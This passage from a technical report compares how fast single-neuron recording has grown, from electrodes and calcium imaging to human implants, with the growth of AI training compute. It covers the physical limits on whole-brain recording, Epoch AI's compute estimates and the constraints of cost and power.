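or about 28 bits per second for each neuron. A calcium sample is a noisy brightness reading that reflects spikes over the previous second or so, and its information content depends on the noise. The information rate is therefore best for rough comparisons, where differences of tenfold or more matter and a factor of two does not.

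Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the information rate of the largest recordings has risen about a hundredfold since 2008. That is about 6.6 doublings in the 17 years to 2025, or one every 2.6 years. The hundredfold figure is rounded, so the true rise could easily be 50-fold, which would give a doubling time of 3.0 years, or 200-fold, which would give 2.2. The 2.6-year estimate lies between the doubling times for electrode counts (5.2 years) and calcium imaging counts (1.6 years). That makes sense because microscopes can record more neurons by sampling each one less often, as in the light beads recordings. A doubling time of about two and a half years describes recording as a whole better than the doubling time of either count, although it rests on a comparison of two dates, not a fitted curve.

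### Simultaneous and pooled counts

The International Brain Laboratory's 2025 map pools 620,000 neurons from 139 mice, about 4,500 per mouse. Even within a single mouse, most of the neurons were not recorded at the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an earlier version of the data with 547 probe insertions in 115 mice, nearly five per mouse. The Allen Institute's largest Neuropixels data set also pools over 200,000 units from 81 mice.

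Pooling recordings across animals works well for finding out what neurons in each part of the brain do on average. The International Brain Laboratory trained all its mice on the same task, turning a wheel in response to a striped pattern on a screen, so the researchers could compare hundreds of brain areas. They could not have recorded that many areas at once in one animal.

But pooling loses most of the information about how neurons act together. Suppose 620,000 neurons came from sessions of 1,000 neurons each. Each neuron would share a session with 999 of the other 619,999, so only about one pair in 620 would be recorded together. For the other pairs, researchers could compare average responses but could not see whether the two neurons fired together at a particular moment.

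Demas and colleagues found that some neurons more than a millimetre apart responded strongly to a touch of the whiskers on the same trials and weakly on others. Averaging over trials removes this pattern, and recording the two places on different days would not reveal it. The shared variation may reflect something internal to the animal, such as how alert it is.

Pooling recordings from different animals loses less information in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It has about 300 neurons, laid out in much the same way in every worm. Researchers can identify nearly all of them by name using coloured labels, then combine recordings of the same neuron from many worms. Individual neurons in one mouse have no such counterparts in another.

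### Coverage, duration and movement

A thousand neurons is more than three times as many as a worm has, but a negligible share of a mouse's. Coverage accounts for this difference by measuring the share of an animal's neurons that were recorded. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term "whole brain" for at least 90% of the neurons, and by September 2025 nobody had recorded that share at single-neuron resolution in any animal.

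| Animal and method | Neurons in total | Recorded at once | Coverage | Freedom to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, calcium imaging | About 300 | About 150 | About 50% | Free |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium imaging | About 80,000 to 100,000 | About 70,000 to 80,000 | About 80% | Head fixed |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage imaging | The same | Up to 19,000 | Up to about 25% | Head fixed |
| Mouse, calcium imaging | About 70 to 100 million | About 1 million | About 1% | Head fixed |
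| Mouse, head-mounted microscope | The same | About 1,000 | About 0.001% | Free |
| Human, Neuropixels during surgery | About 86 billion | About 100 | About 0.0000001% | On the operating table |

Coverage by volume can be much higher than coverage by neurons. The August 2026 voltage recordings cover 85% of the zebrafish brain's volume but at most a quarter of its neurons. One two-photon calcium method covers 80% of the volume and records 52,000 neurons, roughly half to two thirds of the total. News that a team has imaged a "whole brain" often refers to volume.

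Coverage also doesn't account for how often each neuron is sampled. Recording all of a mouse's neurons at 200 samples a second would give an information rate of 20 billion samples a second, assuming the mouse has 100 million neurons. The million-neuron recording covers about 1% of the neurons but reaches about one ten-thousandth of that rate. The best zebrafish voltage recording covers about a quarter of the fish's neurons and reaches about a quarter of the rate for sampling all of them at 200 samples a second.

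The length of a recording also matters. Nine minutes of the million-neuron recording contain about 1.3 billion samples. An electrode recording of 5,000 neurons would pass that in about 21 minutes. Calcium imaging can go on for hours, and researchers can return to the same mouse over months. For example, the MICrONS consortium followed neurons in a mouse's visual cortex through 14 sessions of 80 minutes each over six days. A typical worm experiment recorded each animal for only 16 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the longest recordings in every species cover no more than 1% of the animal's life. This makes slow processes, such as growing up or learning over years, very hard to study with continuous recordings.

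The largest recordings also require the animal to keep its head still. A mouse can run on a treadmill and explore a virtual maze on a screen, but it cannot chase, groom or fight another mouse. Studying social instincts requires recording from animals that can meet each other. Larval zebrafish are difficult to follow because they dart at up to 10 centimetres a second. One solution is to move the chamber to keep the fish under the microscope, but this makes them swim less often and more slowly.

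Microscopes small enough for a mouse to carry have improved, though they still record far fewer neurons. One that weighs under 3 grams can film about 1,000 neurons at four depths. *Simultaneous two- and three-photon multiplane imaging across cortical layers* (Klioutchnikov, Wallace and colleagues, June 2026) describes a head-mounted microscope that records five depths almost at once, across several layers of the cortex, and can return to the same neurons over weeks. Earlier microscopes of this kind could record only one layer at a time, but a count of recorded neurons would hardly reflect the improvement.

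### Recordings in people

Only electrodes can record single neurons in humans. Zanichelli and colleagues consider calcium and voltage imaging unworkable in people at present because both methods require genetic changes and raise ethical problems. Researchers therefore record from people who need brain surgery or volunteer for implant trials, and the recordings cover only small patches of tissue.

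The Utah array, a small grid of stiff silicon needles, has the longest track record of any neural implant. It usually has 96 channels and has worked for years in some patients, but it typically records well below 150 distinguishable neurons.

Neuropixels probes can record similar numbers of neurons from one insertion, but so far only for a short time. In a 2022 study, surgeons inserted them in eight patients during operations and recorded for 10 to 20 minutes. They recorded 596 neurons in total and up to about 100 at once. The brain moves with every heartbeat and breath. The more it moved, the fewer neurons the researchers could identify, though software can correct for some of the movement.

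Such recordings have shown how single human neurons process language. In one 2024 study, eight patients listened to speech while researchers recorded 685 neurons, again a pooled total, in a part of the temporal lobe that processes sound. Different neurons responded to different features, such as consonants, vowels or pitch. Another team recorded 272 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of five patients and found that the neurons' activity reflected the sounds of a word before the patient spoke it. In a third study, of three patients, some prefrontal neurons responded selectively to words with particular meanings, and their responses changed with the sentence in which the word appeared.

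Current implants can record for longer. Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the brain, and it transmits data wirelessly. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in September 2025 that three people with paralysis had used it for more than 4,900 hours, much of that at home. Some threads had pulled back from the brain in one of them, and the company adjusted its software to compensate. The number of electrodes does not show how many separate neurons the implant records. The N1 is designed to let people control a computer, which it does at up to 8 bits per second, and useful cursor control does not require matching every spike to the neuron that produced it.

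The best human recordings follow about 100 neurons at once. In mice, electrodes follow several thousand and imaging follows a million, which is roughly 30 to 50 times as many neurons with electrodes and about 10,000 times as many with imaging. Measured as a share of the brain's neurons, the gap with imaging is nearly 10 million-fold, because the human brain is so much larger.

Stevenson and Kording's trend line for all species passes 100 neurons in about 2001, roughly two decades before the surgical recordings with about 100 neurons appeared in 2022. This estimate of the lag is rough because the trend line averages many experiments. The number of neurons recorded by imaging doubles every 1.6 years, but that growth will not shrink the lag as long as imaging single neurons is impossible in people. Even the slower growth of electrode recordings in animals may not carry over to patients, because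 every extra probe adds surgical risk.

This matters most for proposals to find human values in the brain. Mice can help explain vision, fear or reward, and perhaps some of the machinery behind social behaviour, but they have no views on fairness or honesty to decode. The closest single-neuron evidence from humans concerns the meanings of words, and it comes from a few patients whose recording sites surgeons chose for medical reasons. Methods such as fMRI can cover far more of a person's brain during moral choices, and proposals that can use their pooled signals do not depend on larger single-neuron recordings.

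## When whole brains could be recorded, and what physics allows

The largest recordings cover about 1% of a mouse's neurons and a negligible share of a person's. We can calculate when recordings would cover every neuron by assuming that the number recorded keeps doubling, but this calculation leaves out anything in the brain or the equipment that might stop the growth.

### Dates from the growth rates

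Growing from *N*₀ neurons to *N* neurons at a doubling time of *D* years takes

D × log₂(N/N₀) years.

If electrodes could record 10,000 neurons at once in 2023, recording a whole mouse brain, rounded to 100 million neurons, would take a 10,000-fold increase, or 13.3 doublings. The starting figure is generous, since the largest recordings in 2025 held only several thousand neurons. At 7.4 years per doubling, the increase would take 98 years, until about 2121. At 5.2 years, the better estimate for recent decades, it would take until about 2092. Recording a human brain, rounded to 100 billion neurons, would take 23.3 doublings, until about 2195 at the slower rate or 2144 at the faster one.

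Imaging starts from a higher neuron count and grows faster. Light beads microscopy reached a million neurons in 2021, which is 6.6 doublings short of a whole mouse brain and 16.6 short of a whole human brain. At 1.6 years per doubling, imaging would reach the mouse brain around 2032 and the human brain around 2048.

| Starting point | Doubling time in years | All neurons in a mouse | All neurons in a human |
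|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, 10,000 neurons in 2023 | 7.4 | 2121 | 2195 |
| The same | 5.2 | 2092 | 2144 |
| The same | 3.6 | 2071 | 2107 |
| Imaging, 1 million neurons in 2021 | 1.6 | 2032 | 2048 |
| The same | 2.0 | 2034 | 2054 |
| Imaging, 10 million neurons in 2035 (roadmap's trend line) | 1.6 | 2040 | 2056 |

For electrodes, the doubling time affects the dates far more than the starting count does. If the true count in 2023 was 5,000, each date would be later by one doubling time, or five to seven years. A doubling time of 5.2 years instead of 7.4 makes the date for the human brain 51 years earlier.

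The 2032 date for the mouse already looks too early. If the imaging record had doubled every 1.6 years, it would have grown from one million neurons in 2021 to 5.7 million in 2025, but the largest recording Zanichelli and colleagues found was still about one million. The 2021 record was far ahead of the trend, and the fitted line does not reach one million until about 2030. Projecting from the line instead of the record gives a date of about 2040 for the mouse.

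The imaging dates are also for slow recordings, at about two samples a second. Recording every neuron in a mouse brain at 200 samples a second would require the information rate to double 13.1 times from that of the million-neuron recording. At a rough estimate of 2.6 years per doubling, counted from 2025, recording at this speed would reach the whole mouse brain in about 2059 and the whole human brain in about 2085.

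A comment on an online forum about neurotechnology for AI alignment gives very different dates for recording whole brains with electrodes: 2030 for the mouse and 2104 for the human. Its stated inputs are 10,000 neurons and a doubling time of 7.4 years, but these do not lead to those dates. At that rate, the number of neurons recorded would grow from 10,000 in 2023 to only about 19,000 in 2030. Reaching 100 million by 2030 would require a doubling time of about six months, and reaching 100 billion by 2104 would require about 3.5 years.

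The interval between the two dates is correct, because recording a human brain requires ten more doublings than recording a mouse brain, which takes 74 years. But both dates are 91 years too early, as if the calculation had started from about 52 million neurons instead of 10,000. The mistake barely affects the comment's main point, because the author doubts that electrodes can scale to whole brains and is more hopeful about other methods.

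### How many electrodes a mouse brain would need

Whether the curves can continue depends partly on physics. In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) estimated what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse's brain 1,000 times a second. They assumed that the brain has 75 million neurons in 420 cubic millimetres, and that the equipment could displace at most 1% of that volume and warm the tissue by at most 2 °C. They described all their numbers as first approximations and invited others to find ways round the limits.

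An electrode has to be close to a neuron to detect its spikes. The signal falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) roughly every 28 micrometres. If a spike right beside the electrode is *S* times as strong as the background noise, the electrode can detect spikes up to a distance of about

r = 28 μm × ln S.

Electrodes in 2013 had an *S* of at most about 100, which gives a range of 130 micrometres. Because the signal fades steeply with distance, an electrode with a tenth of the noise would reach only about 190 micrometres. At a range of 130 micrometres, about 130,000 recording sites would put every neuron in a mouse's brain within range of at least one site.

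Each site would then pick up about 800 neurons, and software would have to tell them apart. Marblestone and colleagues treated the electrode as a communication channel whose capacity is limited by noise. Identifying every spike from the 400 more distant neurons to the nearest millisecond would take about 400,000 bits a second, but the channel can carry only about 40,000. Perfect compression could in principle make the data fit, with little capacity left over. They concluded that about 100 neurons per site was a realistic maximum.

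That ceiling implies 750,000 recording sites. The best software of the time could separate perhaps ten neurons per site, which implies 7.5 million sites. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) found that recent probes typically identify no more than about three neurons per site, which would raise the number to 25 million. One Neuropixels probe can read 384 sites at once, so even 7.5 million sites would require about 20,000 probes in a brain that weighs half a gram.

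Each site also needs a wire to the surface. For *N* wires of radius *r* and average length ℓ in a brain of volume *V*, the 1% limit means that

πr²ℓN < 0.01V.

If 7.5 million wires average 4 millimetres long, each can have a radius of no more than about 0.2 micrometres. Chip manufacturers can make wires that thin, so Marblestone and colleagues thought that volume alone was unlikely to rule out the project. A human brain would be harder to wire because it is about 14 times as wide as a mouse's and needs correspondingly longer wires. The 1% limit is a guess. In the experiments that Marblestone and colleagues cite, researchers had put 96 electrodes into rats, displacing less than 0.1% of the brain, and 704 into a macaque, displacing less than 0.01%.

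### Neurons destroyed for each neuron recorded

Inserting such thin wires into the brain is harder than making them. A wire buckles if it is too thin, because its stiffness is proportional to the fourth power of its diameter. According to Kaszás and colleagues, the thinnest probe that can enter the cortex without support is about 5 micrometres across. If each electrode had its own shaft and picked up three neurons, the shafts could be at most 0.6 micrometres thick under the 1% limit. A shaft that thin is nearly 5,000 times less stiff than one 5 micrometres across.

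If each shaft carried many electrodes, the shafts could be 4.6 micrometres thick, close to the thickness that can enter the brain unaided, but each cubic millimetre of cortex would need about 600 of them. Few experiments come near that density. In one that Kaszás and colleagues discuss, researchers implanted 16 carbon fibres, each 7 micrometres thick and 80 micrometres from the next. The tissue reacted strongly enough that the researchers could use the reaction to find where the fibres had been. Inserting shafts also causes bleeding, because the brain's capillaries are so dense that no straight path avoids them all. The damage from one probe can be harmless, but it adds up over thousands of probes.

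The neuroscientist Markus Meister proposed measuring this damage with the "butcher number", the number of neurons an implant destroys divided by the number it records. The forum comment gives about 200 for a Utah array and 2.5 for a Neuropixels probe. Kaszás and colleagues calculated the butcher number for about 30 published experiments. For one Neuropixels recording, they estimated that the probe destroyed 927 neurons and recorded 200, a ratio of 4.6. They estimated losses from the volume of damaged tissue instead of counting dead cells, so different assumptions about the width of the damage could explain why their Neuropixels figures are higher than 2.5.

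The ratio also limits coverage. If an implant destroys *B* neurons for each one it records, and *B* stays the same as more probes go in, the recorded share of the original neurons cannot exceed 1/(1 + *B*).

| Type of probe | Neurons destroyed per neuron recorded (Kaszás and colleagues) | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Utah-style arrays | 188 to 290 | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Neuropixels | 4.6 to 8.7 | 10 to 18% |
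| Best carbon fibres and flexible threads | 1.5 to 2.3 | 30 to 40% |
| Target for recording all cortical neurons | Below 0.05 | Above 95% |

These ceilings are far too high in practice. A mouse whose electrodes had destroyed 60% of its neurons would not behave normally, and recordings from the other 40% would reveal little about a healthy brain.

Flexible threads cause less lasting damage than stiff probes, but they are too flexible to be pushed into the brain on their own. Surgeons attach each thread to a stiff wire, called a shuttle, push both into the brain and pull the shuttle out. The shuttle causes most of the damage. In the experiment that Kaszás and colleagues consider most promising, a team used threads 1 micrometre thick and 25 micrometres wide, with shuttles 25 micrometres across. They recorded 987 neurons within one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, probably 5 to 10% of the active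 neurons there, and destroyed at least 4% of the tissue. Other teams have injected soft electronic meshes through glass tubes. The tissue heals well over several months, but the method can destroy more than 1,000 neurons for each one recorded.

In *Curved Micro-Electrode Arrays* (2021), Meister himself suggests changing the shape of the electrodes. He argues that a stiff array can enter the brain along any helix, like a corkscrew, without slicing sideways through tissue. A suitable helix would reach 3.25 times the volume that a straight array of the same depth can, but it would also be about 3.3 times as long, so it would destroy roughly as many neurons for each one recorded as a straight array would. Curved arrays have a clearer advantage where neurons lie in a thin sheet, as in part of the hippocampus. A circular probe can run along the sheet and record from many more cells than a straight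 one, which crosses it at one point.

Kaszás and colleagues conclude that no probe made outside the brain and pushed into it will record all cortical neurons. The review *Multiregion neuronal activity*, however, cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that arrays of advanced probes may someday record most of them. The disagreement is mainly about how much tissue hundreds of thin, stiff shafts per cubic millimetre would damage. Nobody has tried implanting shafts at this scale, and Kaszás and colleagues acknowledge that results from a few larger implants are a poor guide to thousands of smaller ones. But the evidence from small groups of fibres is discouraging, and a method that depends on thousands of near-perfect insertions deserves scepticism.

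### Heat and scattered light

Microscopes avoid most of this damage, but they put light into the brain, and the tissue turns nearly all of it into heat. Blood carries heat away faster as the tissue gets warmer relative to the blood. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that a steady 40 milliwatts would warm a mouse's brain by the permitted 2 °C. The brain's own activity produces about 15 milliwatts. Experiments lasting less than two or three minutes could use more power because the brain takes that long to warm up.

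Two-photon microscopy, the technique behind light beads, needs short, intense laser pulses. A pulse typically carries about 0.1 billionths of a joule, and each neuron needs at least one pulse per sample. For 100 million neurons sampled 1,000 times a second, that comes to

10⁸ × 1,000 × 10⁻¹⁰ J = 10 watts.

This is 250 times the limit. The same method gives heat estimates for several other techniques that might record a whole mouse brain at 1,000 samples a second.

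| Technique | Estimated power | Compared with the 40-milliwatt limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two-photon imaging with ordinary indicators | At least 10 watts | 250 times |
| Implanted chips as efficient as 2013 radio tags | 8 watts | 200 times |
| Theoretical minimum for amplifiers at 7.5 million implanted sites | 500 milliwatts | 12 times |
| Two-photon imaging with quantum dots | About 100 milliwatts | 2.5 times |
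| Neurons that produce their own infrared light | 0.1 milliwatts | 1/400 |

Quantum dots are tiny crystals that absorb two-photon light hundreds of times better than fluorescent proteins, but researchers would have to get them into the right cells and make them respond to voltage. Neurons that make their own light would need no laser. Fireflies produce light with a suitable chemical reaction, though the light isn't infrared. The reaction would use about a fifth of the energy a neuron can produce, which Marblestone and colleagues considered plausible but taxing for the cell.

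Slower recording needs much less power. At two samples a second, one pulse per neuron per sample would take 20 milliwatts, but real microscopes use many more pulses. Light beads microscopy scans 141 million points a second to record its million neurons, because it covers all the tissue and not just the cell bodies. Even if each point took only 0.1 billionths of a joule, scanning a whole mouse brain this way would take about 1.4 watts, 35 times the limit. A microscope that first located the cells and then aimed only at them could save most of that power.

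Depth is a harder problem. Brain tissue scatters visible light so much that neurons more than a few hundred micrometres down can't be imaged clearly. Infrared light goes further, and two-photon microscopes, which use it, can image neurons a little over a millimetre down. The mouse's cortex is about 1.2 millimetres thick, so most of it is within reach, but most of the brain lies deeper. Half of the mouse's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, so even a recording of the entire cortex would miss more than half of the neurons. In the larval zebrafish, which is transparent, a microscope could record most neurons about once a second by 2013.

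Marblestone and colleagues list several ways to reduce or avoid scattering. Researchers could develop indicators that both absorb and emit infrared light, place small lenses or optical fibres near the neurons, or measure how the tissue distorts a beam and shape the beam to compensate. The correction would have to be very fast because tissue moves and blood flows. No one has yet used these methods to image a whole mouse brain at single-neuron resolution.

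### Getting the data out

Thousands of tiny chips scattered through the brain could record nearby neurons without long wires, but they would have to receive power and send out data. At one bit per neuron every millisecond, a mouse's brain produces about 75 billion bits a second, which Marblestone and colleagues rounded up to 100 billion. A human brain would produce about 100 trillion. Since neurons are silent most of the time, compression could shrink the data about twentyfold for a neuron that fires five times a second, but sending the full shape of each spike would take many times more data.

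Radio is a poor way to send all this. A channel's capacity depends on its bandwidth, the range of frequencies it uses, and on how strong the signal is compared with the noise:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal/noise).

A radio channel's capacity grows in proportion to its bandwidth but only logarithmically with signal strength, so sending data quickly over a narrow channel takes enormous power. With a bandwidth of less than a few gigahertz, sending 100 billion bits a second would take more than 100 milliwatts, and signals at higher radio frequencies lose much of their strength in tissue. Adding transmitters barely helps because they need to be about a wavelength apart to work independently. At 10 gigahertz the wavelength is 3 centimetres, which is longer than a mouse's brain.

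Ultrasound travels much more slowly than radio waves, so its wavelength is far shorter at the same frequency. At 10 megahertz it is about 150 micrometres, which leaves room for many independent transmitters. Ultrasound also loses only about two thirds of its power per centimetre of tissue. Infrared light could also carry many channels, because scattering sends light from different places along different paths.

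Powering the chips is at least as hard. A chip the size of a cell has very little area for collecting energy. In one of the paper's examples, a wire loop 10 micrometres across in a strong alternating magnetic field collects about 15 million-billionths of a watt, while a radio tag needs about 10 millionths of a watt, or about 700 million times as much. Larger chips are more practical. *Distributed implantable microchips as wireless networks for neural sensing and stimulation* (Nurmikko, 2026) reviews silicon chips the size of a grain of sand that would sense neurons and transmit wirelessly as part of a network. These chips still need an efficient way to receive energy through the skin and skull. They are also far bigger than neurons, so they suit brain-computer interfaces better than complete recordings.

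### Whether new methods could break the trend

Recent reviewers agree on the obstacles but differ in how hopeful they are. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to map the wiring of ever larger brains, but expect recordings of single cells to cover only a limited share of those brains "for the foreseeable future". They therefore recommend methods for inferring what neurons do from their connections and molecules. Sheng, Le Floch and colleagues, in *Toward brain-wide lifetime electrophysiology at single-cell single-spike resolution in mammals* (July 2026), set out a roadmap for implanted electronics that would record single spikes across a mammal's brain throughout its life. They call this path promising, but the challenges they name are scaling up, lasting compatibility with tissue, data handling and implantation, including the insertion problem that led Kaszás and colleagues to call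 for something fundamentally different. Lifetime recording is also harder because a probe that works for an afternoon may fail as scar tissue forms around it.

Better optics are the most realistic way to record many more neurons at once in mice. *Multiregion neuronal activity* suggests placing several light-beads systems side by side, each covering about a million neurons, to sample most of the mouse's cortex, though the timing would still be coarse. Because this mostly requires more of the existing equipment, a cortex-wide recording in the 2030s is plausible if the combined lasers do not overheat the brain. A whole-brain recording by 2032 is implausible unless someone solves the depth problem very soon.

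Ultrasound passes through soft tissue much better than light does, which makes it attractive for larger brains, but its resolution depends on its wavelength. At 15 megahertz the wavelength is about 100 micrometres, and a cube of mouse cortex that wide contains about 90 neurons. Seeing single cells would take frequencies of around 100 megahertz, at which tissue weakens the signal 100,000-fold per centimetre and bone weakens it even more. Ultrasound imaging can therefore improve on fMRI, but it doesn't increase the number of neurons recorded individually. Engineered molecules or better image processing may eventually change that. For now, ultrasound's best prospect in single-neuron recording is to carry power and data for implanted chips.

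A more radical idea is to have every neuron keep its own record. An engineered enzyme would copy a known strand of DNA and make more mistakes when the neuron was active. After the experiment, researchers would sequence the copies and infer the neuron's activity from the pattern of errors. Such a recorder would need no wires, lasers or transmitters, and it would work in every cell at once, however large the brain. Timing is the main difficulty, because enzymes that start together soon drift apart. Marblestone and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that even with 10,000 strands per cell, researchers could not time activity to within 10 milliseconds for more than a few seconds, unless something synchronised the enzymes or engineers improved on natural ones. When they wrote, nobody had shown such a recorder working in neurons. It would also require genetic changes and access to the tissue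 afterwards, so it would be unsuitable for living people.

Kaszás and colleagues would prefer to grow the connections inside the brain. Conductive fibres could form within the tissue, or implanted neurons could extend their own branches to the cells of interest and relay signals to the surface. Researchers have implanted such "living electrodes" in rodents, and the cells survived, but nobody has yet controlled which neurons the cells connect to. Kaszás and colleagues think the necessary biology is probably several decades from practical use.

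Past forecasts are a reason for caution about all these judgements. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) reviewed a collection of essays from 2014 and concluded that "We are very bad at predicting exponential technology". He also found that neuroscientists had often been right about which capabilities would be valuable, even when the method they proposed did not work out. Light beads microscopy is a more encouraging example. In 2013 Marblestone and colleagues listed beams a few nanoseconds apart as a way to scan faster, and eight years later that principle produced the first recording of a million neurons, although the laser reached only the upper part of the cortex.

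## How fast AI training compute doubles, and what the comparison shows

Training compute is easier to estimate than the number of neurons in a recording, because it can be calculated from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the chips used. The training compute of frontier language models doubles every 5.2 months, or grows fivefold a year. It doubles about 12 times as often as the number of neurons recorded at once with electrodes has in recent decades, and nearly four times as often as the number recorded with calcium imaging. Most of the growth in compute comes from developers spending more money.

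### How analysts estimate training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its adjustable numbers are called parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, sets out two main methods. The first counts operations. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which makes 6 FLOP in total:

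training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

If a model trains on the same data more than once, each pass counts. For models that use only part of their network for each token, only the active parameters count.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies about 300 billion training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 16 trillion tokens. The later model has 2.3 times as many parameters but trained on about 53 times as much text.

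The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is typically 30 to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. For example, OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took about 2,500 chip-days to train on chips with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

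When developers publish neither kind of detail, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates already rely on an assumed relationship between compute and performance, so they can't be used to study that relationship, and Epoch AI advises excluding them from such analyses.

Epoch AI's most confident estimates of training compute have a 90% range of threefold in either direction, and its most speculative ones, including the estimate for GPT-4, have a range of 31-fold. At fivefold growth a year, a threefold error equals about eight months of progress and a 31-fold error about two years. A trend fitted to dozens of models is more reliable than any single estimate, as long as the estimates aren't all too high or all too low.

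### The fivefold trend

Epoch AI's trend, updated on 5 November 2026, covers models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Their compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four- to sixfold growth a year, so the doubling time is between about 4.6 and 6 months. That is a much narrower range than the 3.6 to 7.4 years for electrodes.

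As with neurons, the growth rate depends on the starting date. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Growth was faster at first because language models started small and were catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Among the ten largest language models, growth in training compute slowed around mid-2020 to about fivefold a year, with a range of 3.1 to 7.3. Training compute for notable AI models of all kinds had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

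Two older estimates still circulate, though both are now mainly of historical interest. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, based on a selection of well-known results. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used about ten times as much data and found a doubling time closer to six months.

Comparing individual record-holders gives slightly slower growth than the fivefold annual trend. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 1,600 times the compute used for GPT-3, which came out 5.1 years earlier, so compute grew 4.2-fold a year. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-3 would have reached about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, more than twice as much. But GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, so growth measured from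 it will tend to look slow.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes in a footnote that data are limited on closed frontier models released after early 2025. The fivefold figure is therefore well supported up to 2025 but less certain for 2026.

### Where the growth comes from

The growth in training compute can be divided up by the physical ingredients of a training run or by money. Epoch AI examined 63 frontier models released since 2018 and fitted a separate trend to each physical ingredient.

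| Source of growth since 2018 | Growth per year | Doubling time | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 1.3 years | About 40% |
| Longer training | 1.53-fold | 1.6 years | About 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 2.0 years | About 27% |

The three factors multiply, so each factor's share of the growth is proportional to its logarithm. The product of the factors is 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI found when it fitted training compute directly. The two figures differ because developers often publish only some of the three numbers, so each trend is based on a slightly different set of models. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had usable data.

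For the comparison with neuroscience, the division by money is more revealing. According to the Epoch AI trends page, the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year and the computing performance that a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2,

which matches the growth in compute. In terms of doublings, rising budgets account for about three quarters of the growth and better value for about one quarter.

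The match is partly luck, because the figures come from different periods and the estimates of cost growth disagree. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI still publishes that figure on another of its pages. If costs had grown only 2.4-fold a year while chips improved 1.49-fold, compute would have grown 3.6-fold a year.

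The costs of individual models provide a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that training cost about $2 million for GPT-3 and $500 million for Grok 4, in 2023 dollars. That is a 250-fold increase, or 2.9-fold a year, which lies between the two published rates. Compute rose 1,600-fold over the same period, so each dollar bought about 6.5 times as much, an improvement of about 44% a year. The costs are rounded to one significant digit, but this figure is close to the 49% that Epoch AI found using a different method.

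Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar improved by 36 to 66% a year (90% range), which means it doubled every 1.4 to 2.3 years. It hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Three years is a short period for a trend, but a longer comparison supports it. Nvidia's GB300, released in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016. That is an improvement of about 49% a year, within Epoch AI's range.

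### What may slow it down

Training runs cannot keep getting longer. They have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which expects developers to reach a sensible maximum of about nine months around 2027. The reason is that a developer who starts later can use better chips and better methods. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date, lasts *T* years and is stuck with the technology available on the day it starts. If technology improves at a continuous rate *g* a year, the value of the run is proportional to

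T × e^(−gT),

which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, an older and lower figure than 1.49. Together they make *g* = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer who can add new chips in the middle of a run has less reason to stop there.

If training runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, growth would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year (5/1.4), and the doubling time would rise to 6.5 months. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but they would have to buy and power them.

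Limits on power have not yet stopped AI data centres from growing. The largest approach a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record-holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Meta plans a site with the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds a larger one first, the record will have grown about 2.5-fold in 14 months, compared with fourfold at the recent pace.

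Large projects also take longer to build. According to another Epoch AI essay, every tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Developers can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new advanced chip factory takes four to five. By this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the simple trend implies. The essay assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, which now looks low. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

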